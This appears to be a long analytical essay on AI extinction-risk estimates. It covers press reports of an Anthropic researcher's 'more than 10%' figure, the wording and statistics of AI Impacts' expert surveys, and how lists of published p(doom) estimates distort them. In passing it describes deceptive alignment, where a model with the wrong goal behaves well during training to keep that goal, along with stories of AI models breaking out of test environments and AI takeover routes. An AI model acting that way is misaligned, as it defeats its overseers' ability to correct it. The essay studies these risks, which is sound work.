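| Nolan | Hubinger | Next decade | Kept | Kept | Missing |
| Axios | Hubinger | Next decade; opening "this decade" | Kept | Kept | Similar point near the end, not credited to him |
| The News International | Hubinger | Next decade; also "within the decade" | Kept | Only "he believes" | Second half |
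| Maxwell | Hubinger | Next decade | Kept; missing from headline and opening | Kept | Begins in first sentence |
| Briefly News | Hubinger, as a former employee | Next decade | Kept | Kept | Missing |
| Chen | Hubinger; headline Coxon | Next decade; headline "by 2030" | Kept; missing from headline | Kept as "personal odds" | Missing |

All eleven reports give the right name, the "more than 10%" figure and the ten-year timeframe somewhere in the text. Most of the errors are in headlines and opening sentences. The reports handled the follow-up worst, and five of them, including three of the most careful, left it out. It was a separate post, so a reporter could quote the first one accurately without ever seeing it.

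Leaving out Hubinger's assessment of present models can change what readers think the danger is. Briefly News quoted a TikTok user who responded to the estimate with "This means it's already out of control," but Hubinger had said almost the opposite about today's models. The British radio station Gaydio put his assessment of them in the second sentence of its story.

### An alarm, an advertisement or a measurement

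Coxon's post had more than 150 million views by 10 September, according to Forlini. Hubinger's had more than 10 million when GDN Online carried a version of the BBC's report. Earlier resignation posts had far fewer views than Coxon's. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives 6.1 million for Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024, and about a million in two days for Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026.

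Lichtenberg's main explanation is timing. By September most Americans opposed new data centres near their homes, and stories about AI models breaking out of test environments had made the danger easier to imagine. He also considers what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it, whatever the evidence. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of the audience doesn't show whether Hubinger was right, and the 10% was still one person's estimate however many newspapers printed it.

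Many readers took the number as a safety warning. The American congressman Ted Lieu used the exchange to call for his AI Kill Switch Bill, and Darren Jones, a former British minister, cited Hubinger's comments in a letter calling for a multinational treaty on AI. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* compared the warning to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. The comparison explains the public's anger well, but it is a weaker guide to the number, because an aircraft engineer would have records of earlier failures to work from. Axios added that inside a lab a 10% p(doom) can be "shorthand for enormous uncertainty".

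Others saw the estimate as advertising for Anthropic, which was weeks away from a stock offering that could value it at $2 trillion. Saying that its product might end the world implies that the product is powerful. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the UN on AI, told the BBC that some of it could be "PR and marketing". She then pleaded with investors not to buy shares in a company with such values. If many investors felt as she did, the estimate would have hurt the offering.

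Coxon had expected the accusation and wrote in his thread that this was "not a marketing stunt". He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before his equity would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. That is good evidence about Coxon's motives but not about Hubinger's, since Hubinger stayed. A better reason to doubt the marketing theory is that Hinton and others had been giving similar figures since long before there were shares to sell. And someone with a financial interest in making a claim may still believe it.

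The computer scientist Cal Newport took Hubinger's estimate as both a threat and a boast. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he wrote that Hubinger was "likely referring" to a narrow class of AI agents, those that run unsupervised for days with hacking tools. He argued that companies could simply stop building these. But in a follow-up that Newport doesn't mention, Hubinger wrote that he was worried about superintelligence and thought the risk from present models was low. Newport doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own, and if he is right, Hubinger's estimate is probably much too high.

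A few writers treated the estimate as a measurement. Briefly News called it "a precise probability", though Hubinger had given only a lower bound. Tom's Hardware joked that it was "just slightly less than" the New York Jets' chance of reaching the playoffs. But "more than 10%" has no upper limit, so it can't be placed just below another figure, and playoff odds, unlike the odds of extinction, can be checked against results every season. Malwarebytes' *Will AI kill us all within the next decade?* (2026) sensibly called the figure a personal assessment but also said that it was "not a forecast", although any probability given for a future event is a forecast.

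### The reasoning behind the 10%

Hubinger's posts argue in outline that AI is beginning to speed up AI research, that this could soon produce superintelligence, and that nobody at Anthropic yet has a plan for controlling it. The BBC noted that he did not spell out how humans would then die. Unlike Bengio, he also gave no probabilities for the steps. Someone could reach 10% by thinking that superintelligence probably won't arrive within the decade (a 20% chance that it does, and a 50% chance that it then kills everyone), or that it probably will arrive but people will probably survive it (80% and 12.5%).

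Hubinger had published longer arguments elsewhere. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, which he wrote with four colleagues in 2019, describes how a model with the wrong goal might behave well during training to keep that goal from being changed, then pursue it later. His 2025 essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that present models are fairly well aligned and that the hardest problems will come with more capable ones, which is close to what he said in the follow-up. Both works explain how alignment could fail, but neither includes a calculation that leads to 10%.

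None of the eleven reports mentions either work. Maxwell came closest, linking to both men's posts and to Anthropic's August safety report, which is probably the one Hubinger meant. According to Maxwell, Anthropic gave a low rating to the risk of catastrophic harm from AI that does research and development on its own, but was less confident of this than before and saw "early signs of potential acceleration". This supports what Hubinger said about present models and, more weakly, his worry about the speed of progress.

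Forlini complained that Coxon offered no screenshots, emails or examples, and the journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting". Their complaint is fair if the question is whether Anthropic or OpenAI has behaved negligently, because internal emails could settle that. But emails could not show whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 30%.

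## Do half of AI researchers put the chance of extinction at 10% or more?

Since 2023 people have repeated the claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity. It comes from a survey that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran in the summer of 2022. The claim is close to one of the survey's results, but only 162 people answered the relevant question, which covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction.

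### What the 2022 survey asked

For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. It received 738 replies, some only partial, for a response rate of 17%. Much of the questionnaire was about how soon machines would match people at various kinds of work, and three questions were about disaster.

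In one of them, the "extremely bad" question, respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist at some point, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They then divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5% and the mean was 14%.

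For the general extinction question, respondents estimated how likely it was that "future AI advances" would make humanity extinct or disempower it in a "similarly permanent and severe" way. The median answer was also 5%. The control question covered the same outcome but named a narrower cause, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the median answer was 10%.

The "extremely bad" question got 559 answers, the general extinction question 149 and the control question 162, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the report on the next round of the survey. Nobody answered both of the last two questions, because AI Impacts gave each person at most one of them.

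None of the three questions is about the probability of extinction alone. One gives extinction only as an example ("e.g.") of an extremely bad outcome, so a respondent could also have counted a permanent worldwide dictatorship. The other two also count disempowerment that leaves everyone alive. Katja Grace (2022), who led the survey, reported the results separately in her first summary, with 5% for an extremely bad outcome and 5–10% for what she called "Explicit P(doom)".

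### How the median can be 5% when 48% gave at least 10%

AI Impacts also reported that 48% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. This is consistent with the median of 5%, which comes from the same answers. Another 25% of respondents answered 0%, and the remaining 27% gave answers in between.

Imagine 100 respondents lined up from the lowest answer to the highest. The first 25 said 0%, the next 27 said more than 0% but less than 10%, and the last 48 said 10% or more. The median is the middle answer, which falls between the 50th and 51st people, both near the upper end of the group of 27. People in that group tend to choose 5%, a round number.

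If three more respondents had said 10%, the median would have been 10% instead of 5%. Writers can truthfully report either that the typical researcher said 5% or that nearly half said at least 10%, depending on whether they want to sound calm or raise the alarm. A few very high answers pull the mean up to 14%, which sounds even worse.

The full set of answers is more informative than any of these summaries. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, published on 8 March 2023, includes a chart with one column per respondent, ordered by the probability they gave to the worst outcome.

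### "The A.I. Dilemma"

The next day Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin gave a talk in San Francisco called "The A.I. Dilemma". They had founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit best known for criticizing social media. One of their slides stated that half of AI researchers believed there was a 10% or greater chance that humans would go extinct from our inability to control AI.

The slide mentions control, so it almost certainly used the control question. Its arithmetic was right, because a median of 10% means that at least half of the respondents, here at least 81 of 162, gave 10% or more. But the slide left out disempowerment, so its audience would have thought the whole 10% was for extinction.

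About two weeks later, Harris and Raskin repeated the claim in a New York Times essay with the historian Yuval Noah Harari, "You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill ...". They put disempowerment back, in brackets, but attributed the danger to future AI systems in general and didn't mention loss of control. Their sentence therefore described the general extinction question, for which the claim is false. The median of the 149 answers was 5%, so at most 74 people, just under half, can have given more than 5%.

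The essay also said that more than 700 people had taken part and attributed the 10% to half of them, but fewer than a quarter of the 738 participants had received the control question. It described the participants as top academics and researchers behind the leading AI companies, though AI Impacts had invited authors of conference papers wherever they worked. A later retelling called the 738 conference "attendees", but thousands of people attend NeurIPS without publishing there.

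In the talk and the essay, Harris and Raskin asked people to imagine boarding a plane when half of the engineers who built it say there is a 10% chance it will crash and kill everyone on board. The analogy has the same weakness as Axios' comparison with Boeing, since aircraft engineers have records of past failures. AI Impacts had asked respondents to "just give us your current best guesses" in a survey that took about 15 minutes.

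### Few answers

The extinction questions drew 149 and 162 answers from 738 respondents because the team, to keep the survey short, showed most questions to only a randomly chosen part of the sample. Some readers concluded instead that about four-fifths of the respondents had skipped these questions. If the people who found such questions silly had refused to answer, the rest would have been unusually worried. Grace replied to this and other criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published on its blog on 31 October 2025. In the 2023 round, people answered on average 96% of the ordinary questions they saw.

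Grace's reply is convincing about whether the sample was fair, since people were chosen at random from the 738, but a small sample is still imprecise. With 162 answers, the share giving 10% or more could easily differ by chance from what all 738 would have said, so "half" might have been anything from about 42% to 58% if everyone had been asked.

### The 2023 survey

AI Impacts repeated the survey in October 2023. It emailed authors from six conferences and journals instead of two, offered each participant $50, and received 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15%. It also added a version of the general extinction question limited to the next 100 years. The table compares the answers in the two rounds.

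| Question | 2022 answers | 2022 median | 2022 mean | 2023 answers | 2023 median | 2023 mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 559 | 5% | 14% | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from inability to control AI | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
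| Extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances within 100 years | Not asked | – | – | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. For the three questions that named extinction and disempowerment, the share was between 41.2% and 51.4%, depending on the wording. The 51.4% must belong to the control question, because that was the only one of the three with a median of 10%. So in 2023 half of the respondents again gave at least 10%, but only for that wording.

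Answers about extinction and disempowerment barely changed between these surveys, even though ChatGPT made AI a subject of everyday conversation in between. The 2023 sample was also large enough to rule out that the 2022 medians were due to the small number of answers.

### What the wording changed

The control question should have produced lower answers than the general one. It covers only cases where AI destroys humanity because people can't control it, which can't be more likely than the general question's broader event, which also includes other cases, such as someone using AI to build a weapon that destroys humanity.

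No individual respondent made this mistake, since nobody saw both questions. In 2022, AI Impacts suggested that the difference might be noise between two small groups, or might come from the representativeness heuristic, the tendency to find a specific and plausible story more likely than the general event that includes it. Noise was a reasonable explanation then, but it became much less likely in 2023, when the control question again had the higher median and its mean was 3.2 percentage points higher, in samples four to nine times as large. That gap in means is more than two and a half times the standard error, so it would rarely occur by chance.

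The time limit made little difference. People asked about only the next 100 years gave the same median as those asked about the whole future, and their mean was less than two percentage points lower. Perhaps most respondents thought that AI would either destroy humanity within a century or never do so. Or they may have been expressing general worry without thinking much about the period.

It is harder to explain why the mean answer was only 9% for the "extremely bad" question but 16.2% for the general extinction question. Answers to the "extremely bad" question should be higher, because an extremely bad outcome covers at least as much as extinction and permanent disempowerment, and the question assumes that very capable AI exists. One plausible reason is the format. Respondents to the "extremely bad" question had to divide 100 points among five outcomes, so they could give more to the worst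 one only by taking points from the other four. They had no such constraint when answering the single question about extinction.

The effects on predictions of timing were larger. When the team asked when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047, but when it asked the same about every *occupation*, the year was 2116. The form of the question also mattered. Respondents who named the year by which they expected a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence put it 17 years away when their answers were combined. Others gave probabilities for fixed dates, and their answers implied it was 34 years away.

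The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called it "a very large survey full of contradictions" in a heading of his commentary *AI Impacts Survey*. Grace and colleagues largely accept the point, writing that such effects suggest even the combined answers are not an accurate guide. They add that the respondents are experts in AI but not, as far as anyone knows, in forecasting.

In the FAQ, Grace says she included disempowerment in the extinction questions to cover any outcome that would effectively end humanity, so the survey can't separate extinction from disempowerment. She adds that "there is some evidence that the fraction is low" for literal extinction, because respondents who wrote comments often mentioned other outcomes. If she is right, the typical respondent's probability of human extinction is below 5%, and anyone who quotes the survey as a measure of "extinction risk" is exaggerating that risk.

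### The people who didn't reply

In 2023, 85% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted didn't take part in its survey. Of those who answered, 38% gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 10% or more. The share among all the researchers contacted could be anywhere from about 6%, if none of the nonrespondents would have done so, to about 91%, if all of them would have. The survey results alone aren't enough to narrow this range, so it matters whether the people who replied differed from those who didn't.

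AI Impacts argues that the response rate was normal. One analysis of 199 surveys found a median rate of 26%, but surveys with more than 20,000 invitations typically get only about 10%. A 2025 study by O'Donovan and colleagues, which surveyed even more AI researchers, had a rate of 4%. AI Impacts did better than that, but a survey with a normal response rate can still be biased.

Better evidence comes from how the survey recruited people. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk, so people worried about extinction had no obvious reason to be keener to respond than anyone else. A careful recipient could still have guessed that the survey covered risk, because the emails gave the team's names and affiliations and linked to earlier surveys. Grace had tried different logos in 2022, including that of Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute,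 and they made no consistent difference to the response rate, though she cautions that this was not a careful experiment.

Few people quit the survey in protest over its questions, either. In 2023, 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. About 15% of those who opened the survey left without answering any questions, but most of them had probably gone before the third page, where human extinction first came up.

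The team also looked up public information on 369 people who had replied and 589 who hadn't. People in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average invitee, women 66%, researchers with at least 1,000 citations 69%, and people in Asia 84%. These differences are substantial, but most probably had little effect on the medians. On the extinction questions, the median answer was 5% among respondents from both industry and academia. It was 10% among researchers who had studied in Asia, so a sample with more of them would have given slightly higher estimates.

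Grace's best argument is that respondents who had thought little about the subject also gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment. The survey asked how much thought respondents had given to the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Those who answered "a little" or "very little" had at most talked about it a few times, so they are unlikely to have joined the survey to promote a cause. Only 10.3% of respondents had a particular interest in the topic, so even if many AI safety researchers took part, they don't explain the 5% median.

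However, the paper's evidence on how thinking about the subject affects people's answers contains an error. In one table, 71% of those who had thought a lot about it gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of more than 10%. In the next table, what appears to be the same group has a median of 5% on the same question, which would mean that at least half of them answered 5% or less. The 71% is probably the mistake, since only 38% of all respondents gave 10% or more. On the extinction questions, the median was modestly higher for people who had thought a lot (9%) than for those who had thought little (5%).

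None of this rules out bias in the other direction, from researchers who consider the survey foolish and refuse to take part. In the 2024 round, Grace gave people who declined a link to explain why. Only twelve did, and two of them said they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research. Twelve people out of tens of thousands are very weak evidence. But suppose one in six of the 2023 non-respondents refused for such reasons and would have answered 0%, while the rest were like the people who replied. The share giving an extremely bad outcome a chance of 10% or more would then fall from 38% to about 33%, and the median would fall slightly below 5%, so the bias would have to be much stronger than this to account for the concern the survey found.

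Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds work on AI safety, funded the 2023 survey, and some critics suspected that the team wanted to please it. Grace answers that much of the money went to participants to reduce bias, and that it would be strange to spend about $100,000 on that and then bias the results on purpose.

### How later writers quoted the 2023 survey

*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) is one of the more careful accounts of the survey. It gives the full range, 37.8% to 51.4%, and refers to consequences as serious as human extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* is less careful. It presents the mean answer to the 100-year question, 14.4%, as "extinction risk", without mentioning that the question also covered disempowerment or that the median was 5%.

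*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) changes "at least 10%" to "more than 10%", and reports that roughly 40% of respondents gave catastrophic outcomes such a chance. The change matters because 10% is a popular answer, and "more than 10%" excludes everyone who gave exactly that figure. Grace and colleagues make the same mistake in one sentence of their own paper, which says that up to 51.4% of respondents estimated "a greater than 10% chance". The median was 10%, so at most half of them can have given a higher figure.

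Some experts predict that AI will lead to human extinction, but most respondents to Grace's surveys did not, since half of them put even the broader outcome at 10% or less, whichever question they answered. In 2023, 68.3% thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of these optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. The press coverage listed on Grace's website nevertheless includes a 2025 headline from The Times, "Experts predict AI will lead to the extinction of humanity".

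### Newer surveys

In July 2025 the forum user AlexChalk (2025) asked, in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, for recent surveys with results like the 5% median. This is a risky way to look for evidence, because surveys chosen for their agreement will agree whatever researchers think. Grace replied that the results of her 2024 round should be out soon, but in October the FAQ still described them as "coming soon".

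*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, another recent survey of AI experts, asked different questions and found that many who were highly skilled in machine learning had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. That makes it harder to treat a survey of machine-learning authors as a survey of experts on extinction, because many of them have never studied the arguments that AI systems could get out of control.

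A survey from autumn 2026 suggests that researchers may have become more worried since 2023. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, about 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said the same of faster progress. The two surveys asked different questions, so any increase can't be measured exactly. Wanting to slow down also doesn't imply a particular probability of extinction, because someone could want a slower pace to limit job losses, or because they think even a 1% chance of extinction is far too high.

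### The 2008 Oxford conference

AI Impacts made an effort to recruit people who had no particular interest in AI risk. A poll at an event about that risk mostly reaches people who are interested in it, since they chose to attend.

In July 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, two researchers at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, informally polled participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford. The median estimate of the probability that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 5%. For extinction from any cause by then, it was 19%.

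Self-selection is more likely to have raised the 19% than any other figure in the poll, because people who think such catastrophes practically impossible rarely attend conferences about them. Its effect on the AI figure is harder to guess. The conference also covered dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics, and participants who came for those might have thought little about AI. The median for AI matches AI Impacts' 5%, but the Oxford poll asked a narrower question, about extinction alone and only until 2100, so its participants were probably more worried than the machine-learning authors.

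### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, compared conference-goers with other researchers, which makes it easier to see how selection affects the estimates. In 2012 and 2013 they sent the same short questionnaire to four groups. Two groups had attended conferences that Müller or both men had organised or hosted. The others were a Greek association of AI researchers and 100 of the most cited authors in the field. Respondents assumed that machines would one day do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and divided 100% among five outcomes, the worst of which was "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

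| Group | Invited | Replied | Mean for existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 (49%) | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 (65%) | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 250 | 26 (10%) | 6% |
| 100 most cited authors | 100 | 29 (29%) | 8% |
| All | 549 | 170 (31%) | 18% |

The conference-goers gave existential catastrophe two to four times the probability that the other researchers did. They were also much more likely to reply, perhaps because they knew the two men. They made up 36% of those invited but 68% of those who answered, so the overall 18% mostly reflects their opinions. Weighting each group by the number of people invited would give a mean of about 12%. The mean for the Greek association and the most cited authors alone would be about 7%.

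The conference-goers could still be right. People who work on artificial general intelligence might see a danger that others overlook, though they might also have chosen the subject because they already expected it to change the world. Participants at the philosophy conference were often critical of bold claims about AI, yet they gave existential catastrophe an 18% chance, so the high estimates didn't come only from enthusiasts.

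Some sceptics refused to answer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at that conference and a famous critic of AI, told the organisers, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." Müller and Bostrom then wrote personally to 28 people who hadn't replied and persuaded three of them to answer. They found no sign that these three expected human-level machines later than the others did, but three people are too few to show much, and the comparison didn't cover existential catastrophe.

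According to the paper's abstract, experts put the chance of a "bad" or "extremely bad" development at about one in three. That figure is the sum of 18% for existential catastrophe and 13% for outcomes that are merely bad on balance, so quoting it as a one-in-three chance of extinction would be a mistake.

Surveys of this kind predate the current debate. Müller and Bostrom recount that the British computer scientist Donald Michie polled 67 colleagues in about 1972. Of those who answered a question about the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half called it "negligible". Most of the others called it "substantial", and a few called it "overwhelming".

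### The Harvard lecture

The audience at Harvard in March 2026 had come to hear Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discuss *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Before he spoke, their median answer was in the 40–60% band, far above the researchers' 5%. Differences in wording, format and date probably explain part of the gap.

Another question in the same poll is a better test of self-selection because it used the exact wording of earlier polls of other groups. It asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 93% of the audience agreed before the talk, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The later date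 may explain some of the difference, and only four of the 89 people in the study's main sample were undergraduates. But a gap of more than 50 percentage points between two groups at the same university suggests that the lecture mostly attracted people who were already worried.

About 180 people attended, and those 89 were the people who could be matched across both polls. After the talk, a conversation and audience questions, their median had moved to the 60–80% band. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 gave a higher one. People who knew little about the subject moved most, with nine of the 15 giving a higher answer and none a lower one. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their answer, and none raised it.

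Soares wrote the study with Greg Kestin, the Harvard physicist who moderated the conversation. They acknowledge that people who have just listened to such a talk may feel pressure to give a higher number. Self-selection can't explain the increase, since the same people answered both times. But we can't tell from their answers whether the talk would have changed the minds of people who saw the book's title and chose not to attend.

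## Can the numbers in a list of experts' estimates be compared or counted together?

Unlike a survey, which asks many people the same questions, a list of published estimates collects answers to whatever each interviewer asked. The best-known list is the table in Wikipedia's article on P(doom), which had 39 rows in December 2026. Each row gives a name, a percentage, a short description of the person and usually a date. The percentages run from 0% for the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen to as much as 99.999999% for Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety.

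Sixteen rows give a single figure, 13 give a range and nine give a bound such as ">10%". Hinton's row has both a range and a bound. This mix alone makes the table hard to summarise. The median is 10% if you take the lowest value each row allows and 50% if you take the highest. The number of people who gave doom at least a 10% chance could be anywhere from 24 to 33, because nine rows allow values both below 10% and above it. One of these is the ">0%" given by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI.

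Even these rough counts assume that every row holds one person's probability of roughly the same event, and several rows don't.

### Five rows and their sources

Wikipedia's list gives "c. 5–50%" for Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, next to the date 23 May 2025, which is when a Wikipedia editor looked up the source page. Legg gave those numbers in 2011, when Alexander Kruel was emailing AI researchers about risk and posting their answers on LessWrong. TIME also dates the interview to 2011. Kruel had asked how likely human extinction was as a result of "badly done AI". Legg replied that it depended on definitions, because extinction within a year of human-level AI is very different from extinction within a million years. For extinction within a year, he wrote that he didn't know: "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." He added, "I don't think anybody has a good estimate of this."

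So the table presents a 14-year-old admission of ignorance as a DeepMind executive's recent range. It also omits the condition that someone has built the AI badly. Kruel's wording varied too. In another version of his questions, in *Interview Series On Risks From AI*, he asks about extinction within 100 years from self-modifying AI that nobody has proved safe. The table also lists the computer scientist Scott Aaronson at 5–50%, but for a different reason. According to a note there, his answer depends on the definition of doom, and he counts all kinds of disasters in which AI plays a causal role.

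The "10–90%" that Wikipedia lists for Holden Karnofsky, a former head of Open Philanthropy, is the range outside which he finds other people overconfident. In 2022 he wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of AI takeover under 10% or over 90%. His own probability could be 15% or 85%. He was also discussing a "nearcast", which he explains on his blog, Cold Takes, as assuming that transformative AI arrives in a world otherwise fairly similar to today's. Wikipedia quotes his sentence in a note, where readers can see that the range isn't his own estimate.

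Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic who used to work at OpenAI, is also listed at 10–90%. His range seems to be his own answer, but the row has no explanatory note and its date may be wrong. It is dated 12 July 2023, while two other rows are dated 7 December 2023, so someone may have swapped the day and the month. Replacing both ranges with their midpoints would attribute 50% to Leike and Karnofsky, a number that appears in neither row.

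Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, wrote in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026) that there was "about a 50% chance we all die" because of the development of AI smarter than humans. He said he wasn't claiming precision and wanted to highlight that the most fundamental debates about AI safety were unresolved. The quoted sentence has no condition, but Wikipedia cites a later post by Irving and notes that the 50% applies only if someone creates superintelligence. The condition makes little difference to Irving, who expects superintelligence in roughly two to three years, according to *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, but it matters much more to a reader who doubts that anyone will ever build it.

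The list gives the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate as 10% and dates it October 2023, when the Australian broadcaster ABC published an article about his work. The number comes from his book *The Precipice*, published in early 2020, before GPT-3. Ord gave a one-in-ten chance that AI with the wrong goals would cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. The list omits that time frame, and the 2023 date makes the estimate look like a reaction to ChatGPT and GPT-4.

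Some rows include context for their numbers. Hinton's row gives 10–20% as his all-things-considered estimate and "more than 50%" as his independent impression, and a note on Christiano's 50% lists his separate figures for extinction and takeover. But that note cites a page that an editor retrieved in October 2026, so people who copied the 50% earlier probably never saw the note.

Rows also change. A copy of the table from June 2025, hosted by PrivacyTools, lists Altman at ">50%", while the current table lists him at ">0%". An estimate of 60% would fit both entries, but most readers would take ">50%" as pessimistic and ">0%" as optimistic.

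### From lists into papers

Researchers use these lists as data. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) cites Wikipedia for experts' probabilities of human extinction from losing control of superintelligence. Wikipedia's article defines p(doom) more broadly, and the paper quotes that definition in a footnote. Two of the six experts' estimates in the paper cover more than extinction through loss of control. Christiano's 50% covers every way of ruining the future soon after powerful AI arrives, and Amodei's 10–25% includes misuse, which the paper does mention.

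The same paper gives Hinton's estimate as 50%, based on an interview in which Jon Erlichman asked him whether he was optimistic that humanity could find a good way forward. Hinton said he was "kind of 50-50 on that", but a person can doubt that things will go well without expecting extinction. Elsewhere, the paper cites a newspaper report that puts his estimate of the probability of extinction within three decades at 10–20%.

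Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also put Hinton at about 50%, along with Christiano. Most of their figures come from a list kept by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development. They write that Legg "quotes" 5–50%, in the present tense. Ord estimated a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe from all causes. They report this as the probability of human *extinction* by 2100, although they quote his broader definition of existential risk in a footnote.

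Their paper then uses the listed figures as targets for a model. It has four probabilities: that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives (p₁), that it takes over (p₂), that its goals are wrong from the start (p₃), and that good goals later go wrong and nobody can correct them (p₄). Doom follows by either of the last two routes:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Growiec and Prettner chose values for the model's four inputs that bring its result close to each expert's figure. For Hinton they used 0.7, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.6, which gives 48%. Setting all four to 0.5 gives 19%, which they match to Bengio's 20%. They warn that the values are illustrations and should not be attributed to the experts. The 19% and Bengio's 20% also describe different events, because the model covers only AI takeover and leaves out deliberate misuse, whereas Bengio's figure includes attacks by people.

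None of this undermines the paper's main conclusion that even a small risk of extinction would justify spending much more on AI safety, because that conclusion depends on how bad extinction would be, not on what Hinton said. These problems matter more to readers who use the paper to find out what experts think.

Journalists also make lists. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) defines p(doom) as the probability of human extinction, but its table of five names includes Amodei's estimate, which covers more than extinction. The following table compares the figures that several lists give for the same people. A dash means the list has no figure for that person.

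| Person | Wikipedia, December 2026 | Growiec and Prettner | Amadori and colleagues | Shendruk | Axios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | >0% | "about 10-25%", jointly with Amodei and Musk | – | >0% | – |
| Amodei | 10–25% | 10–25% | 10–25% | 10–25% | 10–25% |
| Hinton | 10–20% and >50% | About 50% | 50% | – | 10–20% |
| LeCun | <0.01% | 0% in the text, <0.01% in a table | 0% | – | – |
| Musk | c. 10–20% | 10–20% | – | 10–30% | Around 20% |

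The lists agree about Amodei, but this shows only that they copied the same range. For Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who thinks the danger is negligible, one list gives less than 0.01% and another gives zero. The difference is numerically small, but an estimate of zero means that extinction is impossible rather than very unlikely.

A chart from Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* groups people by whether they think outside controls on AI would be enough, and marks those who lead or co-founded companies that build frontier AI. It notes that definitions, conditions and time horizons vary, but still places everyone on one scale from 0% to 100%, which encourages readers to make the comparison that its caption advises against.

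In 2020, Michael Aird used a different format for his database of existential risk estimates. The spreadsheet records where and when each person gave an estimate and exactly what they were estimating, usually by quoting them. It separates conditional estimates from unconditional ones, and estimates of existential catastrophes from estimates of somewhat less extreme disasters, so Irving's 50% and Ord's 10% would be in different columns. But because the database has no single column to sort, it is much harder to turn into a headline or a chart.

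### Who listened to whom

Even if every row gave a probability of the same event over the same period, it would be a mistake to treat the 39 rows as 39 independent pieces of evidence, because the people in the table know each other's opinions.

The list gives Elon Musk's estimate as about 10–20%, and he said he probably agreed with Hinton. Hinton's own 10–20% takes into account the opinions of everyone he knew. If those included Bengio's, the list counts Bengio's views three times, in his own row, in Hinton's and in Musk's.

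Yampolskiy also gave his estimate of 99.999999% because other people had given theirs, though he didn't copy them. TweakTown's *AI safety expert predicts a 99.999999% chance of p(doom)* reports that he found Musk's figure of about 20% too conservative. The post that Wikipedia cites for Yampolskiy's number links to PauseAI's list.

In September 2026, Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* counted nine experts who warned that AI could kill everyone very soon. According to its subtitle, Jacob Coxon's resignation thread prompted some of the others to speak. They may have held these opinions for years, so their agreement is still some evidence. But colleagues who thought Coxon was wrong had less reason to post that day, and a count of warnings leaves them out.

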